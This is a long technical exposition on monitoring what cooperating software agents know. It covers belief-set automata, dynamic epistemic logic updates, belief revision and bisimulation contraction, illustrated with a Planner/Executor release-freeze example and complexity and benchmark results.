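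Bollig and colleagues prove that adding past operators at depth one makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory, even with a single agent and one knowledge operator. Without past operators, a belief set needs only system states, because the state determines which futures are possible. Adding past operators means the set must also record which past conditions each possible execution has met, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. A short formula such as ◇⁻e adds only one bit, which is why testing opacity for a single secret event stays in PSPACE.

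The truth of a formula that refers only to the past never depends on steps still to come, so the monitor's automaton does not have to branch over possible futures. However, restricting formulas to the past does not remove the non-elementary complexity of nesting. Bollig reports that Cohen and Lomuscio (2010) found substantially better bounds only for restricted parts of the past-time logic.

The construction also assumes that time passes in discrete steps. If the observer can see exact real-valued timestamps on events, no algorithm can decide opacity in general, although diagnosis within a fixed delay remains decidable. Bollig also points out that an automaton that reacts only to events cannot update its verdict when no event occurs. If the absence of a notice is informative, the monitor needs a timeout or a regular clock tick to detect it.

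### Keeping only the current belief set

A designer can compute the whole belief-set automaton in advance and store it as a table. The monitor then needs only one fast lookup per observation, but the table can have up to 2^n rows, where n is the number of states of A_φ. Alternatively, the monitor can store only A_φ and the current belief set, and apply the transition rule when each observation arrives. The belief set takes n bits, and an update examines each transition at most once. For n = 20, the belief set takes 20 bits, while the table could have about a million rows. Memory use is also bounded however long the system runs, which is not true of every method that updates a possible-world model with event models.

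This saves only one exponential. For K_P K_E ◇⁻s, the Planner's belief set can contain any of about ten million combinations, each of which includes a belief set of the Executor, so storing it may take ten million bits. The monitor can save memory by listing only the combinations that are currently possible, but uncertainty about what the Executor has seen can make this list long.

The tests made in advance are still needed when belief sets are computed as they arise, because a monitor on S₂ would run without technical problems but never report a lost notice.

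### What offline checkers contribute

Before deployment, a designer could use a model checker for multi-agent systems, such as MCMAS or MCK, to check whether the knowledge version of the freeze rule, □(d_E → K_E ¬p), holds in every execution of the planned system. If the rule fails, the designer can add a message or give the Executor access to the calendar.

According to Kong and Lomuscio's *Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against LDLK Specifications*, MCMAS and MCK supported different semantics for knowledge in 2017. MCMAS supported only observational semantics, in which an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state, as in an interpreted system. MCK also supported clock semantics, in which agents also know how many steps have passed. It supported perfect recall too, but only for a single agent.

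Observational semantics makes belief sets unnecessary because each system state determines whether K_i φ is true. Kong and Lomuscio's extension of MCMAS can therefore compute the states in which a knowledge formula holds and replace the formula with a new proposition that is true in exactly those states. They prove that checking is PSPACE-complete for their logic, which includes nested and common knowledge. However, an agent forgets whatever its local state leaves out. In S₃, if the local state is just the current signal, the Executor knows about the lost notice during the step without a signal and stops knowing about it when the signal turns green again. The designer can correct this by adding to the local state a bit that records whether a signal has ever been missing. For an agent that discards old messages, observational semantics may be the better model, because perfect recall would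 credit the agent with knowledge it has lost.

Offline checking and monitoring can also be combined to verify a single requirement. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) does this for requirements that a group of agents has a strategy to reach a goal. Model checking such requirements is undecidable in general if agents have incomplete information and perfect recall. The procedure therefore extracts the parts of the model in which every agent can tell all states apart, checks those offline, and leaves the rest of the requirement to monitors. If the agents reach the goal in a monitored execution, this shows that they can do so when all of them cooperate, but not that they will do so next time.

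### When the model is unreliable

Bollig distinguishes white-box models, which describe the implementation accurately, from grey-box models, which leave some behaviour open, and from black-box systems. The errors a knowledge monitor can make depend on how its model is inaccurate. If the model contains executions that cannot happen, the belief sets are too large, so the monitor may underestimate what the Executor knows and raise false alarms or miss leaks. Leaving out something the Executor can read has the same effect. The extra executions cannot make the monitor wrongly report that the Executor knows ¬p.

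Missing executions have the opposite effect. Suppose the designer overlooked that the notice service can lose messages. In the model, there is then never a freeze without a notice, so when a notice is lost, the monitor reports that the Executor knows ¬p even though a freeze is in force. With nested formulas such as K_P ¬K_E p, either kind of inaccuracy can produce a false report of knowledge, because including an execution that reduces the Executor's knowledge may add to the Planner's.

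An empty belief set exposes some of these mistakes, but only if the system does something that is impossible in the model. A service that behaves like S₂ shows green whether or not it has lost a notice, so if the monitor's model omits the loss, no observation would contradict the model.

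## Updating the model after each message or observation

Dynamic epistemic logic lets a monitor check knowledge without an automaton of the whole system. The monitor starts with one possible-world model and updates it after each event. The current model records what all agents know, including what they know about each other, so the monitor can test any formula about their knowledge on it. A belief-set automaton works for only one formula, and each level of nested knowledge can add another exponential to its size. To test □(d_E → K_E ¬p), the monitor evaluates K_E ¬p in the current model whenever the Executor deploys. The designer still has to supply the starting model and describe what each agent notices for each type of event.

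### Event models and product update

An event model provides this description. It resembles a possible-world model, with possible events in place of worlds. Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, define it by four parts:

- a finite set E of events that may be happening;
- a relation Q_i for each agent i, which leads from event e to event f when agent i, if e happens, cannot rule out that it is f;
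- a precondition pre(e) for each event, which is a formula that must be true for e to happen;
- a postcondition post(e, p) for each event e and fact p, which is a formula whose truth value before the event becomes the truth value of p after it. If e does not affect p, the postcondition is p itself.

Product update combines the event model with the current model, which has worlds W and relations R_i:

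W′ = {(w, e) : w is in W, e is in E, and pre(e) is true at w}

R′_i leads from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if R_i leads from w to v and Q_i leads from e to f.

p is true at (w, e) if and only if post(e, p) is true at w.

The first line pairs each world with every event that could have happened there. Under the second line, an agent confuses two pairs only if it could not tell the worlds apart before and cannot tell the events apart now. The third line updates the facts. If w was the actual world and e is the actual event, (w, e) becomes the actual world.

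The second line builds in perfect recall, because once an agent can distinguish two worlds, it can also distinguish any worlds that later updates produce from them. Agents also always know how many updates there have been, because every world in the model has gone through the same number. So if an agent can miss an event, the event model has to include "nothing happened" as an alternative that the agent cannot distinguish from the event.

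The two-world model of the Planner and the Executor can come from an update. Suppose there was no freeze yesterday and both agents knew this, so the model had a single world where p was false. This morning the company either declared a freeze, which makes p true, or did not. The Planner reads the calendar and can tell the two events apart, but the Executor cannot. The update produces the worlds w and v with the same relations as before. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic with S5 Models* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) describes a coin toss in the same way, where one person sees the result and the other sees only that the first has seen it.

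### A public announcement: three muddy children

A public announcement of φ is an event model with a single event. Its precondition is φ, it changes no facts, and no agent confuses it with anything else. Product update then deletes every world where φ is false and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces such updates through a version of the muddy children puzzle with three children. Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean, and each sees only the other two. Each possible world is written as three letters, M for muddy or C for clean, in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, so the actual world is MMC.

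| Event | What becomes public | Worlds removed | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | nothing yet | none | 8 |
| The father speaks | at least one child is muddy | CCC | 7 |
| All three children say "I don't know" | no child knows whether they are muddy | MCC, CMC, CCM | 4 |
| Alice and Bob say "I'm muddy" | Alice and Bob each know that they are muddy | MMM, MCM, CMM | 1 |

After the father has spoken, a child who sees two clean faces knows their own face is muddy. So when all three children answer "I don't know", their answers remove every world with exactly one muddy child. Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean, and since CMC has been removed, only MMC remains possible for her. Bob can reason the same way. Carol sees two muddy faces and cannot choose between MMC and MMM until Alice and Bob answer again.

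The monitor has to treat the three "I don't know" answers as one event. He et al. list them as separate turns, but updating the model after each one would give a different result. Alice's answer alone removes MCC, Bob's only alternative to MMC. Bob would then know that he is muddy, so his "I don't know" would be false, and updating the model with it would delete the actual world. A monitor of software agents likewise needs a record of whether each agent answered before or after receiving the others' answers.

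The puzzle also shows that an announcement can make itself false. Alice does not know whether she is muddy when the children say they do not know, but she knows immediately afterwards. The same happens if the Planner announces p ∧ ¬K_E p, "there is a freeze and the Executor does not know it". The monitor therefore has to re-evaluate formulas after each update and cannot only store what agents have announced.

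### The Executor may have read the notice

Many events are neither fully public nor fully hidden. In an example from Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2026), in *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Anne may have read a letter that says whether p is true, and Bob cannot tell whether she has. With the Executor in Anne's place and the Planner in Bob's, the letter becomes a notice that says whether a freeze is in force. The event model has three events:

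- "read yes": the Executor reads that there is a freeze. The precondition is p.
- "read no": the Executor reads that there is no freeze. The precondition is ¬p.
- "unread": the Executor does not read the notice. This can happen in any world.

The Executor can tell all three events apart, but the Planner can't distinguish between any of them. Two worlds and three events make six pairs. "Read yes" is impossible at v and "read no" is impossible at w, so four pairs remain as worlds in the updated model. They appear in the table as w-read, w-unread, v-read and v-unread.

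The Planner can still tell whether a day has a freeze, because it could before. It cannot distinguish w-read from w-unread, or v-read from v-unread. The only pair the Executor cannot distinguish is w-unread and v-unread.

| Formula | Before, at w | w-read | w-unread | v-read | v-unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | true | false | false |
| K_E p | false | true | false | false | false |
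| K_P p | true | true | true | false | false |
| K_E K_P p | false | true | false | false | false |
| K_P K_E p | false | false | false | false | false |
| K_P ¬K_E p | true | false | false | true | true |

If the Executor reads that there is a freeze, it learns p and also learns that the Planner knows p. The Planner does not learn that the Executor knows p. The Planner also loses the knowledge it had before the event that the Executor did not know about the freeze, even if the Executor has left the notice unread.

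If the company sends notices only when there is a freeze, the designer leaves "read no" out of the event model, and the update produces the three-world model with w, v and r. If the Executor is certain to read the notice, the designer leaves out "unread", and K_P K_E p is then true when there is a freeze. De Haan and van de Pol call this last type of event a semi-private announcement, in which some agents learn which of two formulas is true and the others learn only that those agents have found out.

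If the monitor can confirm that there is a freeze but not whether the Executor has read the notice, the actual world could be either w-read or w-unread. K_P K_E p is false at both, so the verdict is "false". K_E p is true at only one of them, so the verdict is "undecided".

### Testing a formula and what it costs

The labelling procedure for model checking fills in the table row by row, with shorter formulas before longer ones. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that it takes polynomial time, because each part of the formula needs at most one pass over the model. *Epistemic Skills* (2025) proves that model checking is also polynomial for a related logic with common knowledge, distributed knowledge and "everyone knows". Model checking stays polynomial when formulas contain public announcements, because announcements only delete worlds.

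General event models make the problem harder. The formula [e]φ means "if e can happen now, φ is true afterwards". Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, prove that model checking for formulas with such operators is PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm needs only polynomial memory because it checks combinations of events one at a time without storing the updated model, but it can take exponential time. For example, a formula about ten successive events with three possibilities each can require it to check 3^10, or about 59,000, combinations for every starting world.

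De Haan and van de Pol show that restricting the setting does little to make the problem easier. It remains PSPACE-complete with two agents whose relations satisfy S5, and it is already PSPACE-hard with two agents, three facts and only semi-private announcements. They found a polynomial-time algorithm for a single agent, provided that the formula specifies which event happens and events change no facts. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) lists the same bounds, which are polynomial for static formulas and public announcements and PSPACE-complete for general event models.

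A question about the future can also be translated into one about the present. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi give the standard rule for knowledge:

The formula [e]K_i φ is true if and only if pre(e) → K_i [f]φ is true for every event f that agent i cannot distinguish from e.

The rule explains why K_P K_E p stays false at w after the notice. The Planner cannot tell "read yes" from "unread", so it could know afterwards that the Executor knows p only if it already knew that the Executor would know p even without reading the notice. A designer can therefore establish before the system runs that the notice needs an acknowledgement. However, Aucher and Schwarzentruber point out that with many events, the translated formula can be exponentially longer than the original.

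A monitor has an easier task because it has already applied the events it observed. It evaluates an ordinary knowledge formula in the current model, which the labelling procedure does in polynomial time. An update also takes time polynomial in the size of the current model, since there are at most |W| × |E| pairs to check. For a public announcement, He and colleagues give a running time proportional to the number of worlds. To predict whether one more message would help, the monitor can apply that message to a copy of the model and test the formula there.

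These bounds depend on the size of the current model, which may already be large at the start. Behnke and colleagues give the example of a card game, where every possible deal needs its own world. The model can also grow, as it did when the notice turned two worlds into four. Over a long run, updating the model can therefore replace the exponential computation needed to evaluate a formula about many events with the memory needed to store a very large model.

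### When the event model is wrong

Suppose the Planner sends the Executor a private notice about the freeze, and the monitor records it as a public announcement of p. The update deletes v and leaves only w. The monitor then reports that K_E p, K_P K_E p and C_G p are true, although the Executor may not have opened the notice. The monitor would therefore let the Planner begin an action that requires common knowledge. If the Executor reads the notice later, the monitor will be right about K_E p but still wrong about K_P K_E p and C_G p.

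Later updates cannot repair this mistake, because product update never restores a deleted world. The monitor detects it only if an event occurs that is impossible in every remaining world. For example, the Executor might ask whether there is a freeze, which it would do only if it did not know. That event has the precondition ¬K_E p, which is false in the only world left, so the new model is empty. An implementation should treat an empty model as evidence of an error, just as it should an empty belief set.

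He et al. treat every observation in a conversation as a public announcement. This is correct in their debugging scenario, where all the engineers hear everything anyone says, but in a system with private channels it would produce the error described above. Recording a public message as private has the opposite effect: the monitor underestimates what agents know about each other, and may block actions even when the agents have all the knowledge they need.

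The designer also has to distinguish an agent that is uncertain about an event from one that does not suspect it. In Aucher and Schwarzentruber's example from the battle of Waterloo, Marshal Blücher receives the Duke of Wellington's message about a joint attack while Wellington thinks that nothing is happening. In the event model, Wellington's relation leads from "Blücher receives the message" only to "nothing happens", so Wellington goes on believing that Blücher is uninformed. If the designer used this model for a Planner that has sent a notice and is waiting for an answer, the monitor would wrongly report that the Planner believes ¬K_E p when the Planner is unsure.

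A precondition can also be too strong. If "read yes" has the precondition p, the monitor concludes that the Executor knows p as soon as the Executor reads the notice. This is justified only if notices are always true when agents read them. If some are forged or out of date, the Executor can read "yes" on a day without a freeze, and the event model has to allow this.

### Correcting false beliefs

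Product update works well for knowledge. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi note that if the relations in both models divide worlds and events into separate clusters, the relations in the updated model also divide its worlds this way. Every agent then always considers the actual world possible, so a true announcement cannot leave it with no possible worlds, as it can when the relations represent belief.

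In the earlier case, the company lifts a freeze at noon and the Executor keeps believing p. In the morning both agents know that there is a freeze, so the model contains only the world w. The event model has two events, "lift", which makes p false, and "nothing happens". The Executor's relation leads from both events only to "nothing happens". The update adds a new actual world v, from which the Executor's belief relation leads only to w.

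The company then publicly announces that there is no freeze. Product update deletes w, the only world the Executor considered possible. B_E φ means that φ is true in every world the Executor considers possible. Since no such worlds remain, B_E φ is now true for every φ, including both p and ¬p. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, show the same failure with Alice, who wrongly believes that she locked her office and then hears that the door was open.

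After this update, a monitor for □(d_E → B_E ¬p) would accept any deployment by the Executor, even if the formula required a different belief. The monitor should therefore check after each update that every agent still considers at least one world possible.

The designer can sometimes avoid the problem by modelling the Executor as uncertain. If the company may lift a freeze at any time without telling the Executor, the model should make "lift" and "nothing happens" indistinguishable to it. The Executor then stops knowing p at noon but acquires no false belief, and the later announcement works normally. This model correctly describes what the Executor's information supports, but to model an Executor that keeps relying on the morning's notice, the monitor needs a way to revise beliefs.

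One established method ranks the worlds by plausibility. An agent believes whatever is true in the worlds it considers most plausible, and an announcement changes the ranking without deleting any worlds. Events are also ranked by plausibility. The updated ranking follows the ranking of events first and uses the old ranking of worlds only when events are equally plausible. When the company announces that there is no freeze, v becomes more plausible than w, and the Executor believes ¬p without contradiction.

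Belardinelli and Zhang prove that this method cannot handle a weaker message. If the Executor believes p and the company says that the freeze *might* be over, the Executor should stop believing p without starting to believe ¬p. This requires the worlds w and v to become equally plausible, which cannot happen with one event for each world. If the two events are equally plausible, the Executor keeps its old preference for w. If they are not, one world is still more plausible than the other. Adding more events does not help. The theorem covers plausibility rankings in which an agent can compare any two worlds.

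They therefore define an operation that adds possibilities. After a message that φ might be false, agent i's new relation is:

R′_i(w) = R_i(w) ∪ {v : φ is false at v} if agent i believes φ at w, and R′_i(w) = R_i(w) otherwise.

Here R_i(w) is the set of worlds that agent i considers possible at w. In the freeze example, the message that p might be false adds v to the Executor's possibilities, so the Executor believes neither p nor ¬p. If the company then announces ¬p, ordinary product update removes w and leaves v, and the Executor's belief is correct and consistent. The operation that added v can add only worlds still in the model, so a monitor that has already deleted v cannot use it.

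The operation can also remove too many beliefs. Suppose the Executor believes both that there is a freeze and that tonight's build has passed its tests. The message adds every world without a freeze, including those where the build has failed, so the Executor loses its belief about the build. Belardinelli and Zhang solve this with a more general event model that specifies which possibilities an event adds for each agent and also covers private messages. However, such an update can make an agent uncertain about its own beliefs even if it was certain before. Belardinelli and Zhang have not yet determined which event models avoid this.

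*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) adapts the standard single-agent postulates, the rules that a revision should obey, to a model shared by several agents. Thielscher and Son note that there is no established theory of how to correct false beliefs in such a model. After a revision, the agent must believe the new information, and its beliefs must be consistent if the information is. If the information is compatible with the agent's old beliefs about the facts, the agent must keep those beliefs and draw the consequences of combining the two.

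Their simplest operator satisfies all of these postulates for a single revision but is too drastic to be practical. When new information contradicts what an agent believes, the operator starts again from a model in which no agent believes anything about the facts except logical truths. Correcting the Executor's belief about the freeze would also erase what the Planner believes about the release calendar.

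A second operator uses an event model and leaves the other agents' beliefs about the facts unchanged. If the Executor considers the new information possible, the operator removes the worlds that contradict it. Otherwise, the operator changes the facts as little as possible in each world the Executor considers possible. This operator also satisfies the postulates for a single revision, but satisfies some of those for repeated revision only under extra conditions.

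Thielscher and Son state that every postulate is satisfied by a variant that changes the facts in all the worlds the agent considers possible, even when removing some of those worlds would be enough. A simple case contradicts their claim. Suppose the Executor considers two worlds possible, one with a freeze and the warning banner on, and one with no freeze and the banner off. When it learns that there is a freeze, it should conclude that the banner is on. The variant instead changes the second world into one with a freeze and the banner off, so the Executor cannot draw this conclusion unless the designer has entered the link between freeze and banner as a separate rule.

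The postulates also restrict only agents' beliefs about the facts, not their beliefs about each other. Under the second operator, all other agents think nothing has happened. Even if the Planner tells the Executor that the freeze is over, the Planner in the revised model still believes that the Executor thinks the freeze is in effect. A monitor for nested beliefs therefore needs an event model that also specifies who knows about the correction.

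## Merging worlds that no formula can tell apart

Each notice that the Executor may or may not have read doubles the number of worlds in the monitor's model. After ten such notices about the same freeze, product update has turned two worlds into 2,048. Nearly all of them are copies, which match on whether there is a freeze and on everything the agents know about it and about each other. A monitor can merge the copies without changing the truth of any formula built from facts, K_i, E_G and C_G. It finds them using a relation between worlds called bisimulation.

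### When two worlds are copies

A bisimulation matches worlds of one model with worlds of another, or worlds within a single model. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the standard conditions. For every matched pair w and w′ and every agent i:

- **Same facts:** w and w′ agree on every fact.
- **Forth:** if R_i leads from w to v, then R_i also leads from w′ to some world v′ that is matched with v.
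- **Back:** if R_i leads from w′ to v′, then R_i also leads from w to some world v that is matched with v′.

Two worlds are bisimilar if some bisimulation matches them. When a monitor cannot determine which world is the actual one, its model has several candidates. A fourth condition then requires each candidate in either model to have a matching candidate in the other. An earlier definition used a weaker condition, so two models could count as bisimilar even when a formula held in one but not the other.

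Bisimilar worlds satisfy the same formulas, by induction on the length of the formula. Let w and w′ be bisimilar. They agree on single facts by the first condition, and "not" and "and" cannot introduce a difference. For knowledge, suppose K_i φ is true at w, and take any world v′ that agent i cannot rule out at w′. By the "back" condition, v′ is bisimilar to some world v that i cannot rule out at w. Since K_i φ is true at w, φ is true at v. The worlds v and v′ agree on the shorter formula φ, so φ is also true at v′. This holds for every such v′, so K_i φ is true at w′. The "forth" condition gives the converse.

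The "forth" and "back" conditions ensure that every finite chain of steps in one model has a matching chain in the other, so the common-knowledge formula C_G φ also has the same truth value at both worlds.

Conversely, worlds in finite models that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar. Suppose w and w′ satisfy the same formulas, but R_i leads from w to a world v that does not satisfy the same formulas as any world i considers possible at w′. For each of those finitely many worlds, some formula is true at v and false there. Let χ be the conjunction of these formulas. Then K_i ¬χ is true at w′ and false at w, which contradicts the assumption.

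### The contraction

The contraction of a model has one world for each class of bisimilar worlds. If [w] is the class that contains w:

p is true at [w] if and only if p is true at w.

R′_i leads from [w] to [v] if and only if R_i leads from some world in [w] to some world in [v].

The second rule does not add uncertainty. If one world in [w] leads to the class [v], the "forth" condition ensures that every world in [w] does. The relation that matches each world with its class is therefore a bisimulation between the original model and the contraction.

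Bolander and Burigana (2024), in *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions*, note that the contraction is also a smallest model bisimilar to the original. For any two worlds in different classes, some formula is true in one and false in the other, so no single world can replace both, and any equivalent model needs at least one world per class. This assumes that the monitor has first removed every world that cannot be reached from the actual world through a chain of relations.

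A monitor can contract its model between updates because bisimilar models stay bisimilar after the same event. If worlds w and w′ are matched, they satisfy the same formulas. The precondition of an event e is a formula, so e can happen at both worlds or at neither. Postconditions are formulas too, so the new worlds (w, e) and (w′, e) agree on the facts. If agent i cannot rule out (v, f) at (w, e), then i cannot rule out v at w, and the "forth" condition gives a match v′ for v that i cannot rule out at w′. Event f can happen at v′ because it can happen at v, so i cannot rule out (v′, f) at (w′, e). The "back" condition works the same way. The same argument applies to each later event, so the monitor can contract after every event and still give the same verdicts.

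### Ten chances to read the same notice

Suppose the Executor has ten chances to read the notice about whether a freeze is in force, and the freeze status does not change. As before, the Planner never sees whether the Executor has read the notice. At each update, the event in a given world is either "unread" or whichever of "read yes" and "read no" matches the facts. Ten updates therefore produce 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 worlds, one for each combination of freeze status and reading history.

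These worlds form four classes:

| Class | Number of worlds | Classes the Executor cannot rule out | Classes the Planner cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, read at least once | 1,023 | this class | both classes with a freeze |
| Freeze, never read | 1 | both "never read" classes | both classes with a freeze |
| No freeze, read at least once | 1,023 | this class | both classes without a freeze |
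| No freeze, never read | 1 | both "never read" classes | both classes without a freeze |

Worlds in the same row agree on the facts and lead to the same classes, so they are bisimilar. No two rows can merge, because p separates the first two rows from the last two, K_E p separates the first from the second, and K_E ¬p separates the third from the fourth.

The result has the same structure as the four-world model after a single notice. If the monitor contracts the model after every update, each further notice turns four worlds into eight and contraction brings them back to four, so the monitor never has to store the 2,048 worlds.

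### Finding the classes

Comparing every pair of worlds directly would be awkward, since whether two worlds match depends on whether their successors match. Partition refinement avoids this by starting with large blocks of worlds and splitting them only when it finds a difference:

1. Put all worlds with the same facts into one block.
2. For each world, list its facts and, for each agent, the blocks to which that agent's relation leads. Bolander and colleagues call this list the world's signature.
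3. Split every block whose members have different signatures.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no block splits. The remaining blocks are the classes of bisimilar worlds.

Step 1 divides the 2,048 worlds into two blocks of 1,024, one with a freeze and one without. The first round separates the worlds where the Executor has never read the notice from the rest, because the Executor's relation leads to both blocks only from those worlds. Each block of 1,024 therefore splits into a block of 1,023 and a block of 1. The second round splits none of the resulting four blocks.

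The algorithm never separates bisimilar worlds, because they have the same signature in every round. When it stops, worlds in the same block agree on their facts and lead to the same blocks, so being in the same block satisfies all three conditions for a bisimulation.

Suppose the model has n worlds and its relations have m links in total. Each round examines every link once, and every round but the last adds a block, so there are at most n rounds and this simple version takes time roughly proportional to n × m. The standard algorithm, which *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* credits to Paige and Tarjan (1987), chooses its splits more carefully and takes time proportional to m log n. The number of links can matter more than the number of worlds. The 2,048-world model has about 2.1 million links, almost all of them the Planner's. When the monitor contracts after each notice, the resulting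 eight-world model has 42 links.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* describes splitting a block according to which of its worlds can be reached from another block. This works for knowledge, where the links run both ways. Belief links can run in one direction only, so the algorithm has to use the links leading out of each world, as the signatures do. Otherwise it could merge two worlds in which an agent has different beliefs.

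### Recognising a state the monitor has met before

When ordinary partition refinement contracts two bisimilar models, the results can have the same structure but different names for their worlds. A monitor would then have to search for a suitable renaming to recognise that the models are equivalent.

Bolander and colleagues avoid this search by putting all possible signatures in a fixed order. Their algorithm creates, splits and numbers blocks in that order, so it takes the same steps on any two bisimilar models. They prove that the contractions are identical, including the numbering. The monitor can then store contracted models in a hash table and find an earlier one in roughly constant time.

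In the notice example, every notice produces the same contracted model, though any of its four worlds may be the actual one. The monitor can compute the verdicts and the effect of another notice once for each of these four cases, then look them up. As long as a system keeps returning to a limited number of contracted models, its monitor can work like a finite automaton without anyone constructing the automaton in advance.

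### Measured savings

Bolander and colleagues tested their algorithm in a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In one test problem, two agents take turns flipping a coin, and only the agent who flips it sees the result. Without contraction, the number of worlds doubles with each flip, although only the latest result still matters. Contraction keeps the model at exactly two worlds. The planner's running time then grew roughly in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas without contraction it grew at least exponentially. An older planner that used a simplified contraction had the same exponential growth because it did not detect the duplicate worlds.

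*Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) greatly reduced the computation needed by a different method. It studied a system that repeats the dining cryptographers' procedure many times to send anonymous messages. An agent sends a 1 by reversing its announcement, as a cryptographer who has paid does, so each round reveals only whether an odd number of agents sent a 1.

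With three agents in a ring, the coins multiply the number of worlds by eight each round, and by 2^18, or 262,144, over six rounds. The copies of each world differ only in how the coins fell, which does not affect what the agents know about the messages. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden therefore replaced each round with a trusted third party that collects the agents' bits in private and announces whether the number of 1s is odd. They proved by hand that the two versions are bisimilar with respect to the original agents and the variables the versions share. The simpler version therefore gives the same answers, even about nested knowledge, but cannot answer questions about the coins.

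The proof depends on the coins that an agent cannot see. Suppose Alice wonders whether Bob sent a 1 and Carol a 0, or the other way round. If Bob and Carol share a coin, reversing it would change both announcements and cancel the effect of swapping their messages, so Alice cannot tell the two cases apart. If Bob and Carol share no coin and Alice shares one with each of them, she can work out both messages. The third party would then hide information that the real protocol reveals. A ring of agents avoids this problem, but the theorem as printed does not state the condition.

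The experiments used the model checker MCK with perfect recall. In the tested protocol, n agents use n rounds to reserve slots and another n rounds to send their messages. The table shows how long MCK took to check anonymity after a given number of rounds.

| Agents | Rounds | Original protocol | With a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 335 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| 3 | 6 (complete) | 7,350 seconds | 17.8 seconds |
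| 4 | 1 | 340 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 4 | 8 (complete) | out of memory | 249 seconds |
| 5 | 1 | out of memory | 91 seconds |
| 5 | 10 (complete) | out of memory | 1,990 seconds |

For the complete protocol with three agents, the simpler version was about 400 times faster. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden also checked whether the system correctly records when a sender knows that all the others know someone is sending its message. This check took 34 seconds with the simpler version instead of 7,350.

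Partition refinement will probably save a monitor less than this, because MCK never had to build the large model. A monitor that computes contractions must build the full model after each update before shrinking it. If the designer can prove in advance that some detail is irrelevant, leaving it out of the event model takes less computation than removing it after every event.

### When contraction costs more than it saves

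Contraction wastes time when no worlds merge. Bolander and colleagues found this in a pathfinding problem where agents cross a grid without knowing each other's destinations. Every action consisted of a single event, so updates made no copies for contraction to merge. With contraction turned off, the new planner was about 43 times faster than the older one, compared with 19 times faster with contraction on. If both figures refer to the same instance, they suggest that contraction roughly doubled the new planner's running time.

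How a program implements bisimulation can matter even more. Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP*, built a planner in answer set programming, where the programmer writes logical rules and a solver searches for solutions. They added a bisimulation test to recognise states the planner had already visited. In a problem with three agents and a coin in a box, the test made no difference for plans of two actions but increased the running time from 16 to 279 seconds for plans of seven. Burigana and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the stage that writes out the rules for all relevant combinations of values. Although the experiment tested comparing states rather than contracting them, it is a reason to implement partition refinement as an ordinary algorithm rather than as logical rules.

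A monitor does not have to contract after every event, because skipping a contraction never changes a verdict. It can wait until the model exceeds a certain size, and contract less often if recent attempts have removed few worlds. Contracting after public announcements is also worthwhile because, although they create no copies, they can remove the differences between existing worlds. In the four-world notice model, a public announcement of p leaves two worlds, one where the Executor had read the notice and one where it had not. The Executor now knows p in both, so they merge into one.

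### What contraction discards

A contracted model no longer records how the agents came to know what they know. In the notice example, it shows that the Executor knows p, but not when or how often the Executor read the notice. If the company later finds that the third notice was forged, the monitor cannot determine from the model whether the Executor relied on that notice alone. To answer such questions, the monitor needs a separate event log from which it can rebuild the model.

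The designer could instead record the history as facts, but then worlds with different recorded histories cannot merge. If the model records how many times the Executor has read the notice, contraction leaves 22 worlds, two for each count from 0 to 10 (one with a freeze and one without). If it records each of the ten occasions separately, all 2,048 worlds remain.

Contraction can also destroy distributed knowledge. Suppose the company gives each agent a secret bit, chosen so that the two bits are equal exactly when a freeze is in force. Neither agent learns anything about p from its own bit, but together they can work out whether p is true. If p is the only fact in the model, there are four worlds, one for each pair of bits. The two worlds with a freeze are bisimilar, and so are the two without one. Contraction merges each pair, leaving two worlds that neither agent can tell apart, so D_G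 p changes from true to false. If p were a secret, a monitor for □¬D_G p would not detect the leak. Recording both bits as facts prevents this, because no two worlds then have the same facts.

Requirements that go beyond ordinary knowledge may need a different kind of bisimulation. *Computational Aspects of Plan-Dependent Model Equivalence* (Areces, Fervari and Mondejar, 2026) develops one for knowing how, which applies if the Executor must know how to restore a working release. Its method finds a smallest equivalent model in polynomial time, but deciding whether two models are equivalent is coNP-complete, as hard as checking that a propositional formula is always true. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can give all equivalent models identical contractions for knowing how, although the ordered algorithm does this for ordinary knowledge.

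Removing unreachable worlds can also cause problems for a monitor that revises beliefs. If the Executor firmly believes p, the world v, where there is no freeze, may be unreachable from the actual world. Product update will never use v again, but Belardinelli and Zhang's operation for weakening a belief will. A monitor that uses this operation should therefore merge bisimilar worlds but keep the unreachable ones.

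## Why the model keeps growing

In the last example, contraction kept the model at four worlds because all ten notices were about the same freeze. If the notices are about different things, or if each message adds another level of knowledge about knowledge, the model can keep growing even when the monitor contracts it after every event.

### How fast it can grow

Product update pairs worlds with events, so an event model with m events multiplies the number of worlds by at most m, and n such updates multiply it by at most m^n. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) use this bound in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind Based on Dynamic Epistemic Logic* to study how hard it is to keep track of other people's beliefs.

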